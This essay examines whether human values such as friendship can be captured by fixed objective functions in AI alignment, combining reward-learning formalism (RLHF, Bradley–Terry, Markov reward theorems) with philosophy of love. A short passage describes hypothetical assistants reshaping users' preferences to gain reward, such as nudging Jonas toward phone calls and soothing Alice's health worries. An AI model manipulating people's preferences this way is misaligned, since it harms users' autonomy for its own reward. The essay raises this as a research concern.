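# Can human values be specified as fixed objective functions? Changing and relational preferences in AI alignment

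## What does it mean to give an AI a fixed objective function?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Most researchers in the field start by expressing what people want as a mathematical function that gives higher numbers to better results, then build or train a system to maximize that number. A fixed objective function is one that the designers settle before the system acts and that does not change afterwards.

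A fixed objective function works very well for chess, because winning means the same thing today as it did last year. Researchers disagree about whether one can work for human values in general. The hardest cases are values such as affection and friendship, which grow out of years spent together, attach to a particular person rather than to anyone similar, and change the people who hold them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea of a fixed objective to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that one should maximise the expected value of an action, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced money with an inner quantity he called utility, and in the twentieth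 century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned these ideas into a set of axioms. The founders of AI adopted this approach. Russell calls the result the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest.

### Preferences, utilities and rewards

A preference is someone's ranking of one option or outcome above another. Suppose Jonas asks an AI assistant to help him decide how to spend his Sundays with Mara, a friend of twenty years. If he ranks a walk by the river above lunch in town, that is a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a ranking gives little information. It could mean that Jonas would choose the walk, that he would enjoy it more, or that he judges it better all things considered, and it leaves out his reasons.

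A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole course of events, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising the expected value of such a function. One condition is transitivity, which means that if Jonas prefers a walk over lunch and lunch over the cinema, he must prefer the walk over the cinema. Another is completeness, which means that for any two options he either prefers one or finds them equally good. If Jonas's preferences meet all the conditions, a utility function can describe them even if he has no such numbers in his head.

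A utility function can score a long series of events as a whole, such as a year of Sundays. Engineers usually use a reward function instead, which scores each step of an AI system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error which actions bring high scores. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward.

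Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the temperature of the room. The actions are heater on and heater off. The room warms or cools according to its physics, and the reward is 1 whenever the temperature lies within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The system looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes the expected total as high as possible. For a run of T steps, with s for the state and a for the action, the total is

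U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

(Many versions also give later rewards less weight than earlier ones.) The thermostat's reward is a Markov reward, meaning it depends only on the latest step. Yesterday's temperature is irrelevant to whether the room is comfortable now, so the reward leaves out nothing that matters.

### Learning the function from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to a question, so engineers try to learn one from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert credits with the success of ChatGPT, they start with a language model that can follow instructions and collect people's comparisons between pairs of its answers. They ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. They then use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts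 the answer people would prefer and serves as the reward function.

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two options, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose the reward model gives the river walk a score of 2 and lunch a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that Jonas will pick the walk with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 3 would raise that to about 95%, and equal scores would give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores.

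Training uses the formula in reverse, to work out scores from people's choices. For each recorded comparison, the engineers compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if Jonas picks the walk and 1.31 if he picks lunch. Training adjusts the scores to make the average loss as low as possible.

Suppose Jonas always picks the walk when Mara is well and lunch when she is tired, and that each happens half the time. If the data leave out how Mara is, the best-fitting gap is zero, and the reward model represents Jonas as indifferent even though he follows a firm and considerate rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, accordingly treats the formula as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss, and treats a reward model as a proxy rather than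 a measuring device.

Once the reward model is ready, the engineers train the language model to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. In the standard version, each episode is one prompt and one answer, so the score doesn't take into account anything that happens afterwards.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

A "fixed" objective can mean any of four things, and an objective can be fixed in one sense without being fixed in the others.

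A fixed objective function may be one that stays the same over time. Jonas makes his comparisons this spring, when he and Mara like long walks. Five years later, his knees are bad and they would rather sit in her kitchen and talk, but the assistant still scores Sundays by the spring data. His preference is non-stationary, meaning that it changes over time, and gradual change of this kind is called preference drift. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment techniques nonetheless model what people want with a single static reward function.

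Now suppose that Jonas's outlook never changes at all. The assistant can still go wrong if its function depends only on the present situation and ignores the past. On most Sundays Jonas would rather go out with his cycling club than see Mara two weeks running. Last month, though, she sat with him every evening after his father's funeral, and this Sunday is the anniversary of her own father's death. He wants to be with her. Nothing in him has drifted, and a year ago he would have endorsed the same rule. His preference is history-dependent: how he ranks the options in front of him depends on what happened earlier. Tan and colleagues give the wish to keep a promise as an example, and note that a reward function can express it only if someone has put the relevant history into the description of the present state. (There are theorems on exactly when a Markov reward is enough.)

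"Fixed" can also mean that the function is the same in every context and towards every person. The assistant works out that Jonas enjoys dry humour, old films and walking, and it finds him Oskar, a colleague who has all these tastes and lives closer than Mara does. A function that scores companions by their qualities would rank Oskar above Mara. But Jonas's value is relational, meaning that he values Mara herself and would not accept someone else with the same qualities in her place. A function that ignores context has a similar problem, because what Jonas chose when entertaining visitors from work is a poor guide to what he wants with an old friend. According to Tan and colleagues, the comparisons behind most reward models are similarly narrow judgements, such as how well a response follows an instruction, and the resulting scores are unlikely to carry over to other settings. Developers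 also usually pool many people's comparisons into one score.

Finally, "fixed" may mean that the function is unaffected by the system that optimises it. Walks with Mara sometimes fall through and phone calls hardly ever do, so an assistant rewarded for plans that succeed has an incentive to suggest calls. Jonas gets used to them, and after a year he really does prefer a call to a walk, while the assistant earns more reward than ever. Russell warns that a machine may gradually mould people's preferences in ways that make them easier to satisfy.

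Changes that an AI causes in a person's preferences are easy to confuse with ordinary change over time. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and some time afterwards asks it for fast food. She may have changed her mind on her own. Or the assistant may have soothed her worries about her health, having learned in training that this led to more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. Her request is the same in both cases, so a function that only tracked her latest preferences would treat them alike.

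The obvious reply to most of this is to give the function more inputs, such as the date, the history of the friendship, the occasion and the fact that the companion is Mara. The function then stays fixed while its outputs vary. I think this reply answers much of the loose criticism, because a rule like "make up for the Sundays you missed" is itself constant, but the reply also has a drawback.

Tan and colleagues explain that a utility function with no limits on its form can fit any behaviour. A function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of Sundays Jonas has lived through and 0 to everything else matches his record perfectly but gives no guidance about next week. Influence raises a different problem. Carroll and colleagues note that even if the designer adds the person's changing state of mind to the inputs, someone still has to decide which state of mind to use for scoring outcomes.

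### Why designers want a fixed function, and who has doubted it

A fixed objective has practical advantages. Engineers can test a system against it, compare two systems on the same scale, and rank candidate answers and keep the best. Even Großmann (2026), a firm critic, grants the point about testing in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He argues that if nobody fixes the intention in advance, people can describe almost any harmful result as "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Optimisation also needs a target. Lambert writes that the classical guarantees of reinforcement learning assume an environment whose statistics do not change. The approach has a strong record where the goal is clear. Russell credits the standard model with GPS route-finding, Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo's defeat of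 Ke Jie at Go in 2017.

Russell nevertheless calls the standard model a mistake. He argues that outside the laboratory, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly, so a machine should stay uncertain about the objective and keep learning about it from what people do. His alternative departs from the standard model less than it sounds, because in its simplest form the human still has a reward function and knows it, and the machine has to find out what it is. Russell drops the assumption that the machine knows the objective, but leaves how to handle changing human preferences as an open research problem.

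Others object to fixing the objective. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) says that RLHF, preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning (which infers a reward function from observed behaviour) all assume that a single objective can represent human preferences and that its authority does not change over time. Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow norms suited to their social roles. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) attributes the problem to what he calls closure, the moment when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. He does not object to specification as such, and he thinks closed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor from outside.

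Spizzirri's version seems the most careful, because developers do not keep one function forever. Lambert describes leading models as the product of many rounds of training, and companies now also set out the behaviour they want in prose, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A reward model may be fixed during one round and replaced in the next. Whether such updates are enough depends on how fast values change and whether the new comparisons come from people the previous system has already changed.

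### Three separate questions

Critics and defenders often talk past each other because the dispute contains three questions:

1. Does a fixed function that represents the person's values exist?
2. If it exists, can anyone learn it from the evidence available?
3. If someone has learned it, should an AI system optimise it?

A utility function can represent a person's values exactly only if those values have the right structure. Jonas might have to choose between a job abroad and staying near Mara, and find that he prefers neither. The options aren't equal to him either, because a slightly higher salary wouldn't make him prefer the job. Tan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. If such gaps are real, no utility function represents his preferences exactly, however much data he supplies. Spizzirri reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some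 basic human values have no common measure.

An objective function that captures a person's values could exist even if a machine could not learn it from their behavior. Russell gives the example of a losing chess player. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude from the losing move that the player wanted to lose. Spizzirri adds that the same choice may express a deep commitment, a passing whim, conformity, or a misunderstanding of the options. A friendship also provides little data. Jonas spends each Sunday in only one way, so a year yields just fifty-two observations, and by the time there are enough to learn from, he may want something else.

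Even if the assistant had exactly the right function and could fill every Sunday with the highest-scoring plan, Jonas might object that he wanted to choose the plans himself, since thinking about what Mara would like is part of being her friend. Mara, whose preferences were never in the function, might object too.

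## Does affection depend on a shared history?

If asked why he is so fond of Mara, Jonas will probably say that she is funny, loyal and a good listener. These sound like good reasons, but they have two awkward implications. If her qualities are what he is fond of, he should be at least as fond of anyone wittier and more loyal, and he should begin to lose interest in her if she loses her sense of humour.

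Bagley (2015), in *Loving Someone in Particular*, finds both problems in Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights*. Catherine Earnshaw tells her servant Ellen Dean that she loves Edgar Linton because he is handsome, young, cheerful and rich. Ellen replies that there are other handsome, rich young men, and that Linton won't always be handsome and young. Catherine admits that she really loves Heathcliff, because his soul and hers are the same. Bagley points out that this doesn't obviously help, because someone else might have a similar soul, and souls change too.

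The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) calls the kind of love at issue personal love, which is roughly caring about another person as the person she is, for her own sake. It includes love for friends and relatives as well as lovers. *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* (Wong, 2025) identifies two features of personal love that are hard to explain together. It is selective, because people have reasons for loving one person and not another. It is also constant, because it survives many changes in the other person and the arrival of someone better. Mara's wit and beauty can explain why Jonas picked her, but not why he would still love her if she lost them or he met someone else who had them. Her being a person is permanent, so it could explain why his love lasts, but it can't explain why he loves her and not Oskar, who is also a person.

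### Qualities as reasons

On the quality view, a person's valuable qualities justify loving her. Plato held a version in which that quality is beauty. The view explains well how love begins and why people want to be loved for some qualities and not others. Wong's example is a beautiful woman who thinks of herself as a poet and wants her partner to love her for her writing.

Defenders have tried several ways to explain why a lover would not leave the beloved for someone with better qualities. Troy Jollimore argues that a lover absorbed in the beloved's attractions cannot appreciate the same attractions in others. Wong answers that this may describe how lovers behave but does not show that they are reasonable, and that someone so alert to good qualities would feel their loss all the more. Neera Badhwar argues that each person expresses her qualities in her own style. Styles are rarer than qualities,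 but Badhwar concedes that a style is itself a set of qualities, so another person could in principle have it.

Thomas Hurka accepts the quality view but raises a different worry about it, which Bagley reports in a later survey, *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*. Someone's intelligence is a good reason to admire her, but it is unclear why it would be a reason to want her to be happy.

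Another argument for the view comes from Ingmar Persson, who reasons that a person can only cause love through some feature she has, so what people love must be the feature. Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, replies that this confuses the ground of love with its object. People first identified water by how it looked and behaved, yet the word "water" came to refer to the substance, H2O. Similarly, Mara's jokes may have started the friendship without being what Jonas is now attached to. This reply rebuts Persson's argument, but it doesn't explain what justifies the attachment once it exists.

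### Love without reasons, and love for a reason everyone supplies

Perhaps nothing justifies it. Harry Frankfurt held that love gives us reasons for acting but isn't itself a response to reasons. He described it as "volitional", meaning that it consists in fairly stable motives that shape a person's preferences and limit what she will do. On this account, Jonas's love for Mara helps produce his ranking of companions rather than resulting from it. The replacement problem also disappears, since he never had a general reason for loving her that could apply to Oskar.

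Frankfurt's view implies that anything could be a proper object of love. Bagley imagines someone with an involuntary, selfless concern for a picnic table, who drives back every weekend to clean it and replace its rotting beams. This concern has every feature of love that Frankfurt lists, yet it looks more like a compulsion than love. If some loves make no sense, then love is subject to reasons of some kind.

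Velleman (1999), in *Love as a moral emotion*, looks for the reason for love in something every person has. He starts from Immanuel Kant's theory of respect, in which each person has a rational nature whose worth has no price and allows no comparison. Velleman treats respect as the minimum response this worth requires and love as the optional maximum. In his view, a person who loves someone becomes vividly aware of that worth and drops the emotional defences she keeps up with most people. A friend's way of walking or laughing matters because it expresses the friend's worth as a person.

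Velleman can therefore explain constancy easily, because Mara will still be a person when she is no longer funny. His answer to the replacement problem is that treating Mara as irreplaceable means valuing her in a way that rules out comparing her with others, which is possible even if Oskar deserves the same treatment. His account also allows for the lover to change. He describes becoming absorbed in lacrosse and Morris dancing because his sons had taken them up.

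But Velleman's account has trouble explaining why we love one person rather than another. If all that makes Heathcliff lovable is his rational nature, which Linton shares, Catherine has no more reason to love Heathcliff than Linton, and she has good practical reasons to switch. Bagley compares Velleman's kind of specialness to what children hear in preschool, that everyone is special, which is true but doesn't comfort a person who wants to be special to somebody.

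Lord (2026), in *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses*, tries to repair the view with two cases. In the first, Ifrah and Italo fall in love when young, and Italo would naturally explain his love by citing her sharp wit and integrity. In the second, decades later, Italo has become secretive, irritable and reckless. Lord thinks Ifrah's love may reasonably fade, but that it would be monstrous to say she is no longer allowed to love him. The first case calls for reasons particular to the beloved, and the second for a reason that survives drastic change.

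Lord's solution is that dignity, the worth that all persons share, works like a colour. Every red thing is some exact shade of red, and every person likewise has dignity in some exact way. Ifrah's wit and integrity are part of her way of having it, so they really are reasons to love her. When Italo's old traits disappear, others take over the same role, and he remains lovable. This explains how a worth that everyone shares can give reasons to love a particular person for their own traits. But Lord has to appeal to the couple's relationship to explain why Ifrah should stay with Italo when other people have dignity in more agreeable ways.

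### The relationship as the reason

In 2003 Niko Kolodny proposed that the reason for loving someone is one's relationship with her. A man might love one woman because she is his sister and another because she is his wife. Between friends or partners, the relationship is a history of caring about each other that still continues. On his view, loving someone means treating the relationship as a reason to look after her interests and to be emotionally affected by what happens to her.

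Shared history then explains both halves of the puzzle. Jonas hasn't known Oskar for twenty years, even if Oskar is funnier, and his twenty years with Mara remain even if she stops being funny. Kolodny also has a strong argument that some love is more than optional. Suppose you woke up and your closest friend meant nothing to you, although neither of you had changed and you remembered everything. You would be alarmed and think something had gone wrong with your emotions, much as if you had stopped fearing an obvious danger. Frankfurt and Velleman can both call this a misfortune, but Kolodny can also explain why it seems like a mistake.

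Kolodny's theory doesn't make love unconditional. In one of his examples, a respected historian devotes himself to denying the Holocaust but remains as caring towards his wife as ever. Kolodny thinks she may stop loving him, because she can no longer respect him as an equal.

If mutual concern is what justifies love, the first person to love seems to have no justification. Kolodny says that friendly dealings gradually give rise to concern, but Wong objects that colleagues, and salespeople and their customers, have friendly dealings too.

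Bagley argues that Kolodny has the order of explanation backwards. Suppose you are happily married to Smith and once dated Jones for a semester. If you had married Jones instead, and everyone's character were the same, Kolodny's reasoning would make Jones the lovable one and Smith a pleasant acquaintance. Bagley finds that absurd and concludes that your reasons for loving Smith lie in what Smith is like. The example is less decisive than it looks, because Bagley himself says that love changes people and that personality is hard to separate from memories and shared projects. If a long marriage helps make people who they are, we can't change whom you married and keep everyone's character the same, as the example requires.

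Lord offers a compromise in which a person's qualities provide reasons to love them, and a relationship alters the weight of those reasons. Similarly, an exhibition's last day strengthens the reasons to see a good exhibition but gives no reason to see a bad one. Ifrah's wit gives anyone some reason to love her, and her life with Italo makes that reason much weightier for him. He has no such history with a wittier rival, so his reason to love the rival isn't strengthened in this way. Naar, in *The possibility of fitting love*, likewise locates the reasons in a person's qualities as they appear within a relationship. The compromise avoids an unpleasant result of Kolodny's theory, that an orphaned hermit with no relationships would be unlovable whatever his merits.

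### Working it out together

The theories discussed so far take the lover's standards as given, and differ from Bagley's view that friends and lovers partly create their standards together. He explains how with an example from rock music. Keith Richards recalled that the Rolling Stones recorded *Exile on Main St.* with no preparation. He also said that the joy of playing in a band comes from being with people who want to do the same thing as you. But if nobody had planned the music, it isn't obvious what they all wanted to do.

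Bagley answers that the musicians shared an aim whose content they hadn't yet settled. A player chooses a riff because it feels right, even though he can't say what it expresses. What he and the others play next helps settle what it expresses. The opening riff of "Happy" is upbeat, but it becomes defiant and almost pleading once the voices and drums join in. In another song, the same notes might have been merely cheerful.

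Bagley argues that people work out their values in a similar way, and that those who love each other do it as partners. Say Mara laughs at something Jonas had found solemn. He takes her laughter as some reason to think it funny, and his later choices build on hers. After twenty years, neither could say which of them had contributed what to their idea of a well-spent Sunday. If Jonas now compares Oskar with Mara, the standards he uses come from his life with her. He would have developed different standards with a different friend, so he has no neutral way to rank the two. Such love also persists as the two people change, because they love each other for values that are still developing and so expect each other to develop. It can still end if one of them changes fundamentally, or if they turn out to share less than they thought.

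Wong admires Bagley's account but doubts that a shared history matters as much as the account requires. Some people who quarrel for years become lifelong partners, and some harmonious pairs end up hating each other. People also love newborn babies, who have no history to share, and people with Alzheimer's disease who have forgotten theirs.

In his survey, Bagley in effect accepts part of this. He distinguishes five kinds of love, each with its own reasons: love for someone's humanity, attachment through a shared history, a response to kindness and trust, love of a person's beauty in a broad sense, and the improvised kind. He adds that his own theory would explain concern for a friend's good only as a means to continuing the partnership, and that his concern for his friends is more than that. This pluralism seems right, and it implies that only some kinds of affection depend on a shared history.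 A friendship like Jonas and Mara's takes years to develop, though a parent can love a baby on the first day.

### Does love follow the person or the changes?

In 1986 two philosophers published opposing papers on what it means to call love historical. Robert Kraut compared love to a proper name. According to Saul Kripke's theory, a name refers to its bearer through a chain of past uses, whether or not the speaker can describe the bearer correctly. Somebody whose only belief about Chubby Checker is that he wrote "The Twist" is mistaken, but still refers to him when using his name. Kripke called such terms rigid. Kraut argued that love for a woman called Lisa is similarly rigid. Her qualities may have prompted it, but it attaches to her and doesn't transfer to somebody with similar qualities and a different past.

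Amélie Rorty replied that love has "historicity" in another sense, which is that the people in it keep changing each other. She called such love dynamically permeable. Loving someone and seeing her truthfully changes a person, so he comes to see and love her differently, which changes him again. In Rorty's example, Louis falls in love with Ella partly for the crisp way she plays Scarlatti. Living with her, he learns to value the sequence of her moods and how she bends her head when she listens to music. He wouldn't now leave her for a better harpsichordist. But Rorty says he would be a lunatic to love her at sixty exactly as he did at twenty, and cruel to keep loving her for her Scarlatti if an accident had mangled her hands. She suspected that people who want to be loved "for themselves alone" really want to be sure that the love will last.

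Grau thinks Rorty misunderstood Kraut. "Rigid" love could mean love for a person rather than her qualities, love that survives every possible change, or love that wants the other person never to change. Rorty has good arguments against the last two, but Kraut defended only the first and wrote that "every love has its limits". Grau adds that someone who loves a set of qualities has more reason to want them frozen, since any change might take away what he loves. He answers Rorty's suspicion with the example of a man with a month to live, who can't hope for a lasting love but may still care a great deal whether his partner loves him or just his blue eyes and skill at croquet.

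Grau seems right about this, and if so, Kraut and Rorty mostly don't disagree, because Kraut was describing whom Louis loves and Rorty was describing how he loves her. Louis can love the same woman for forty years even if the way he loves her changes every decade.

The remaining disagreement is whether a shared past matters in its own right or only through its effects. Derek Parfit imagined falling in love with Mary Smith, who then uses a machine to make an exact copy of herself, including apparent memories of the romance. Parfit claimed that he ought to love the copy. In his view, ordinary replacements fail because they lack the shared memories and habits, and the copy has them all. Grau interprets Rorty as holding a similar view. Grau himself thinks the past also matters in its own right, and the copy was not part of that past, even though she has its effects.

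Grau says that attachment to particular people is so basic that no further justification can be given for it, just as none can be given for wanting to go on living yourself rather than have someone just like you live instead. This is a fair defence against the charge of irrationality, but it wouldn't persuade Parfit, who rejected that concern for oneself too.

Wong finds gaps in both 1986 accounts. Rorty's does not guarantee that two people will change in ways that suit each other, and even if Louis learns to love Ella's moods, another woman might express such moods better. Kraut's has the opposite problem. The past can't be undone, so if it justifies love now, it is hard to see how it could ever stop justifying it.

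Wong's own proposal adds the present and the future. A relationship justifies love if both people interpret its past, understand its present and anticipate its future in similar ways, at least with regard to some aims that help make them who they are. Jonas and Mara might both remember the weeks after his father's funeral as the time when they became more than walking companions, and both expect to grow old near each other. If one of them came to see those weeks as a burden, they would no longer agree about what happened then, even though the events would be the same. Wong can therefore explain how love can lose its justification even though its past cannot change. A newborn shares no view of the past or the future, but Wong does not claim that these grounds for love are necessary.

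The friend who suddenly means nothing and Ifrah's right to go on loving a difficult old man are good arguments for constancy. There are also good arguments for change. Grau says people would be puzzled if he became horribly immoral and his partner's attitude stayed exactly the same, and Lord accepts that abuse can outweigh even the reasons that a long marriage has strengthened. The most plausible position is that an existing attachment doesn't need to be justified again each day, but a serious enough change can still end it.

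### Four features a formal model would have to capture

Jonas loves Mara, and a complete list of her qualities would not identify her as the person he loves. A model would therefore have to record who someone is separately from what she is like. Philosophers have often noted that people see those they love as irreplaceable (Kreft, 2022, *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*). Parfit and Persson doubt that this view is justified, and philosophers who think it is disagree about why. But a model of what people value has to include the attachments they actually have, even if Parfit is correct that they would be wiser without them.

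Affection might depend on the past in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the past matters because it has left memories, habits and trust, and Parfit can agree with this. In the stronger sense, two people who are exactly alike today could deserve different affection because only one of them shared the past. Grau accepts the stronger claim and Parfit rejects it, while Frankfurt and Velleman don't base love's justification on history at all. The difference affects whether a function of the present situation could represent such a value.

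Almost everyone agrees that love changes people, but philosophers dispute how far the change goes and whether it is part of what love is or just a common result. Robert Solomon held that lovers redefine who they are through each other. Robert Nozick wrote that lovers form a "we", pooling their well-being and some of their right to decide alone. Critics such as Alan Soble object that if two people's interests merge completely, neither can make a sacrifice for the other. Marilyn Friedman takes a milder view, comparing love to a federation in which two people do many things together but remain separate agents. Even on her view, a person may come to judge the relationship by standards she didn't have when it began, which leaves open whether her earlier or later standards should count.

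*Dependence on the other's response* is the most disputed of the four. Kolodny requires mutual concern between friends, and Bagley's improvising partners have to recognise each other as partners. But love can be one-sided. In Plato's *Symposium*, Alcibiades loves Socrates, who doesn't love him back in the same way. Sara Protasi argues that such love is valuable because it gives someone a special place in one's life without demanding the same from them. Deborah Brown adds the case of someone who loves a person in a permanent coma. A friendship, however, has to be mutual. Jonas hopes Mara will come on Sunday because she wants to see him. If she comes only out of pity, he doesn't get what he hoped for, even if they take the same walk and say the same things.

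## Can one fixed function represent values that depend on history?

When Jonas first met Mara, he valued an afternoon with her no more than one with any other pleasant stranger. Ten years later he much preferred her company. A fixed function can represent this change if its inputs include enough of the past. How much is enough depends on the structure of his preferences.

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It says that having a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, which is received step by step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is true exactly when preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a fifth that limits the effect of the past on later preferences.

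### Four axioms and a function of the whole past

The axioms concern preferences between histories. A history is a sequence of steps, each consisting of something the agent observes and something it does. For Jonas, it could be a list of his afternoons in order. Because the future is uncertain, the axioms also cover lotteries, such as a coin toss between a year of walks and a year of lunches. A ≽ B means that Jonas likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means that he is indifferent between them.

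- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any probability p between 0 and 1. If Jonas prefers a walk to lunch, he must also prefer a coin toss between a walk and the cinema to a coin toss between lunch and the cinema.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which B ~ pA + (1−p)C.

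By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Jonas's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if he ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u over histories. We can construct u by scoring the best history 1 and the worst 0. Continuity guarantees that Jonas is indifferent between any other history and some lottery over these two, and the chance of the best history in that lottery is the other history's score. If he is indifferent between a year of lunches and a 70% chance of the best history (with the worst otherwise), the year of lunches scores 0.7. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once we fix them, his preferences determine every other score.

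These axioms allow preferences to depend on the past in any way. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that can reach the same place by two routes and then continue in either of two ways. The agent may prefer one continuation after the first route and the other after the second without breaking any of the four axioms. Jonas doesn't break any of them either by preferring Mara to a stranger after ten years but not before.

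The function u also yields a reward for each step. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, define

r(t; h) = u(h then t) − u(h)

The reward for an afternoon is thus the amount by which it improves Jonas's history. Adding up these rewards gives back the utility of the whole, because the intermediate terms cancel. For three steps, with ε for the empty history,

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(t₁t₂)] = u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(ε)

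So if Jonas satisfies the four axioms, a fixed function represents his values however much they depend on history. But r(t; h) may depend on everything in h, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a system with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

### What a Markov reward requires

A Markov reward r(t) depends only on the latest step. Such a reward exists only if preferences satisfy another axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. The axiom concerns strength of preference, which they first have to express using only rankings.

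Suppose Jonas prefers A to B as strongly as he prefers C to D. Then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). He must therefore be indifferent between a fair coin toss that yields A or D and one that yields B or C. A biased coin can express "half as strongly" or any other multiple in the same way.

Temporal γ-indifference requires that each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, and that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of any preference between them by γ(t). Written as a ranking of lotteries, for all A and B,

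1/(1+γ(t)) · (t then A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t then B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · A

If γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses. Jonas then doesn't mind which of two histories is delayed until after t, even if he much prefers one of them. If γ(t) is below 1, it discounts whatever comes after t.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function, a Markov reward and a discount for which u(ε) = 0 and

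u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t comes before h, whereas in r(t; h) it came after. For the main step of the proof, let A be any history h and B the empty history ε, and define r(t) as u(t). The two lotteries in the axiom must have the same expected utility. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t then h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). Since u(ε) is zero, the formula follows.

Their paper also shows how to construct the reward and the discount from a person's rankings. For example, the procedure finds the discount for an afternoon by comparing one such afternoon with two in a row. If one scores 1 and two score 1.9, the formula gives 1.9 = 1 + γ(t) × 1, so γ(t) is 0.9.

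### Mara and the stranger

Let m be an afternoon with Mara, n an afternoon with a stranger, and s ten years of friendship with Mara. Before any shared past, the two afternoons are equally good, so u(m) = u(n). After ten years Mara's company is better, so u(s then m) > u(s then n). But the theorem gives

u(s then m) = r(s) + γ(s)u(m)

u(s then n) = r(s) + γ(s)u(n)

Subtracting the second line from the first,

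u(s then m) − u(s then n) = γ(s)(u(m) − u(n)) = 0

This contradicts the assumption that Mara's company is better after ten years. (Applying the formula to each of the many steps in ten years multiplies their discounts together, so s can stand for their product.) So no Markov reward defined on these steps can represent Jonas's preferences.

Allowing γ to be greater than 1 would not help, because the multiplier applies to all of Jonas's preferences and so cannot make Mara matter more relative to everything else. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh study an axiom they call memorylessness, under which the past never changes which of two futures is better. It leads to the same formula, except that the multiplier can be any positive number. Suppose Jonas had preferred Mara to the stranger by 0.1 from the start. If ten years with her produced a multiplier of 30, that gap would grow to 3. But if he had also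 preferred coffee to tea by 0.1, that gap would grow to 3 as well.

Their paper arranges such conditions in order of strength:

| Conditions on preferences | Form of the utility | What the past can do |
|---|---|---|
| The four axioms only | any function u(h) of the whole history | change any later preference |
| plus memorylessness | u(t then h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0 | strengthen or weaken all later preferences by the same factor |
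| plus additivity | u(t then h) = r(t) + u(h) | nothing |
| plus path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | nothing, and the route to the last state has no value either |

Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, because judges score the performance itself. Additivity gives the plain sum of rewards that engineers use most. Silviu Pitis argued in 2019 that a single fixed discount excludes some reasonable preferences, and that the discount should depend on the state and the action.

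Even a preference that involves no deep attachment can depend on history. Suppose Jonas wants to spend one day of the weekend with Mara and the other with his cycling club, in either order. After a Saturday with Mara he prefers the club on Sunday, and after a Saturday with the club he prefers Mara. A Markov reward defined only over Sunday's options has to rank them the same way in both cases. In 2021 David Abel and colleagues used an example of this form, in which the acceptable policies are those that act differently in two states. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the general result that no Markov reward can express certain divisions of policies into good and bad.

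### A memory for attachment

The weekend problem has an easy solution. If the description of Sunday includes what Jonas did on Saturday, a Markov reward can rank Sunday's options correctly. The same method works for Mara. Add to the state a number k, between 0 and 1, for how attached Jonas is to her, and suppose it changes each week as follows:

after an afternoon with Mara, k becomes k + 0.01(1 − k)

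after a week without her, k becomes 0.99k

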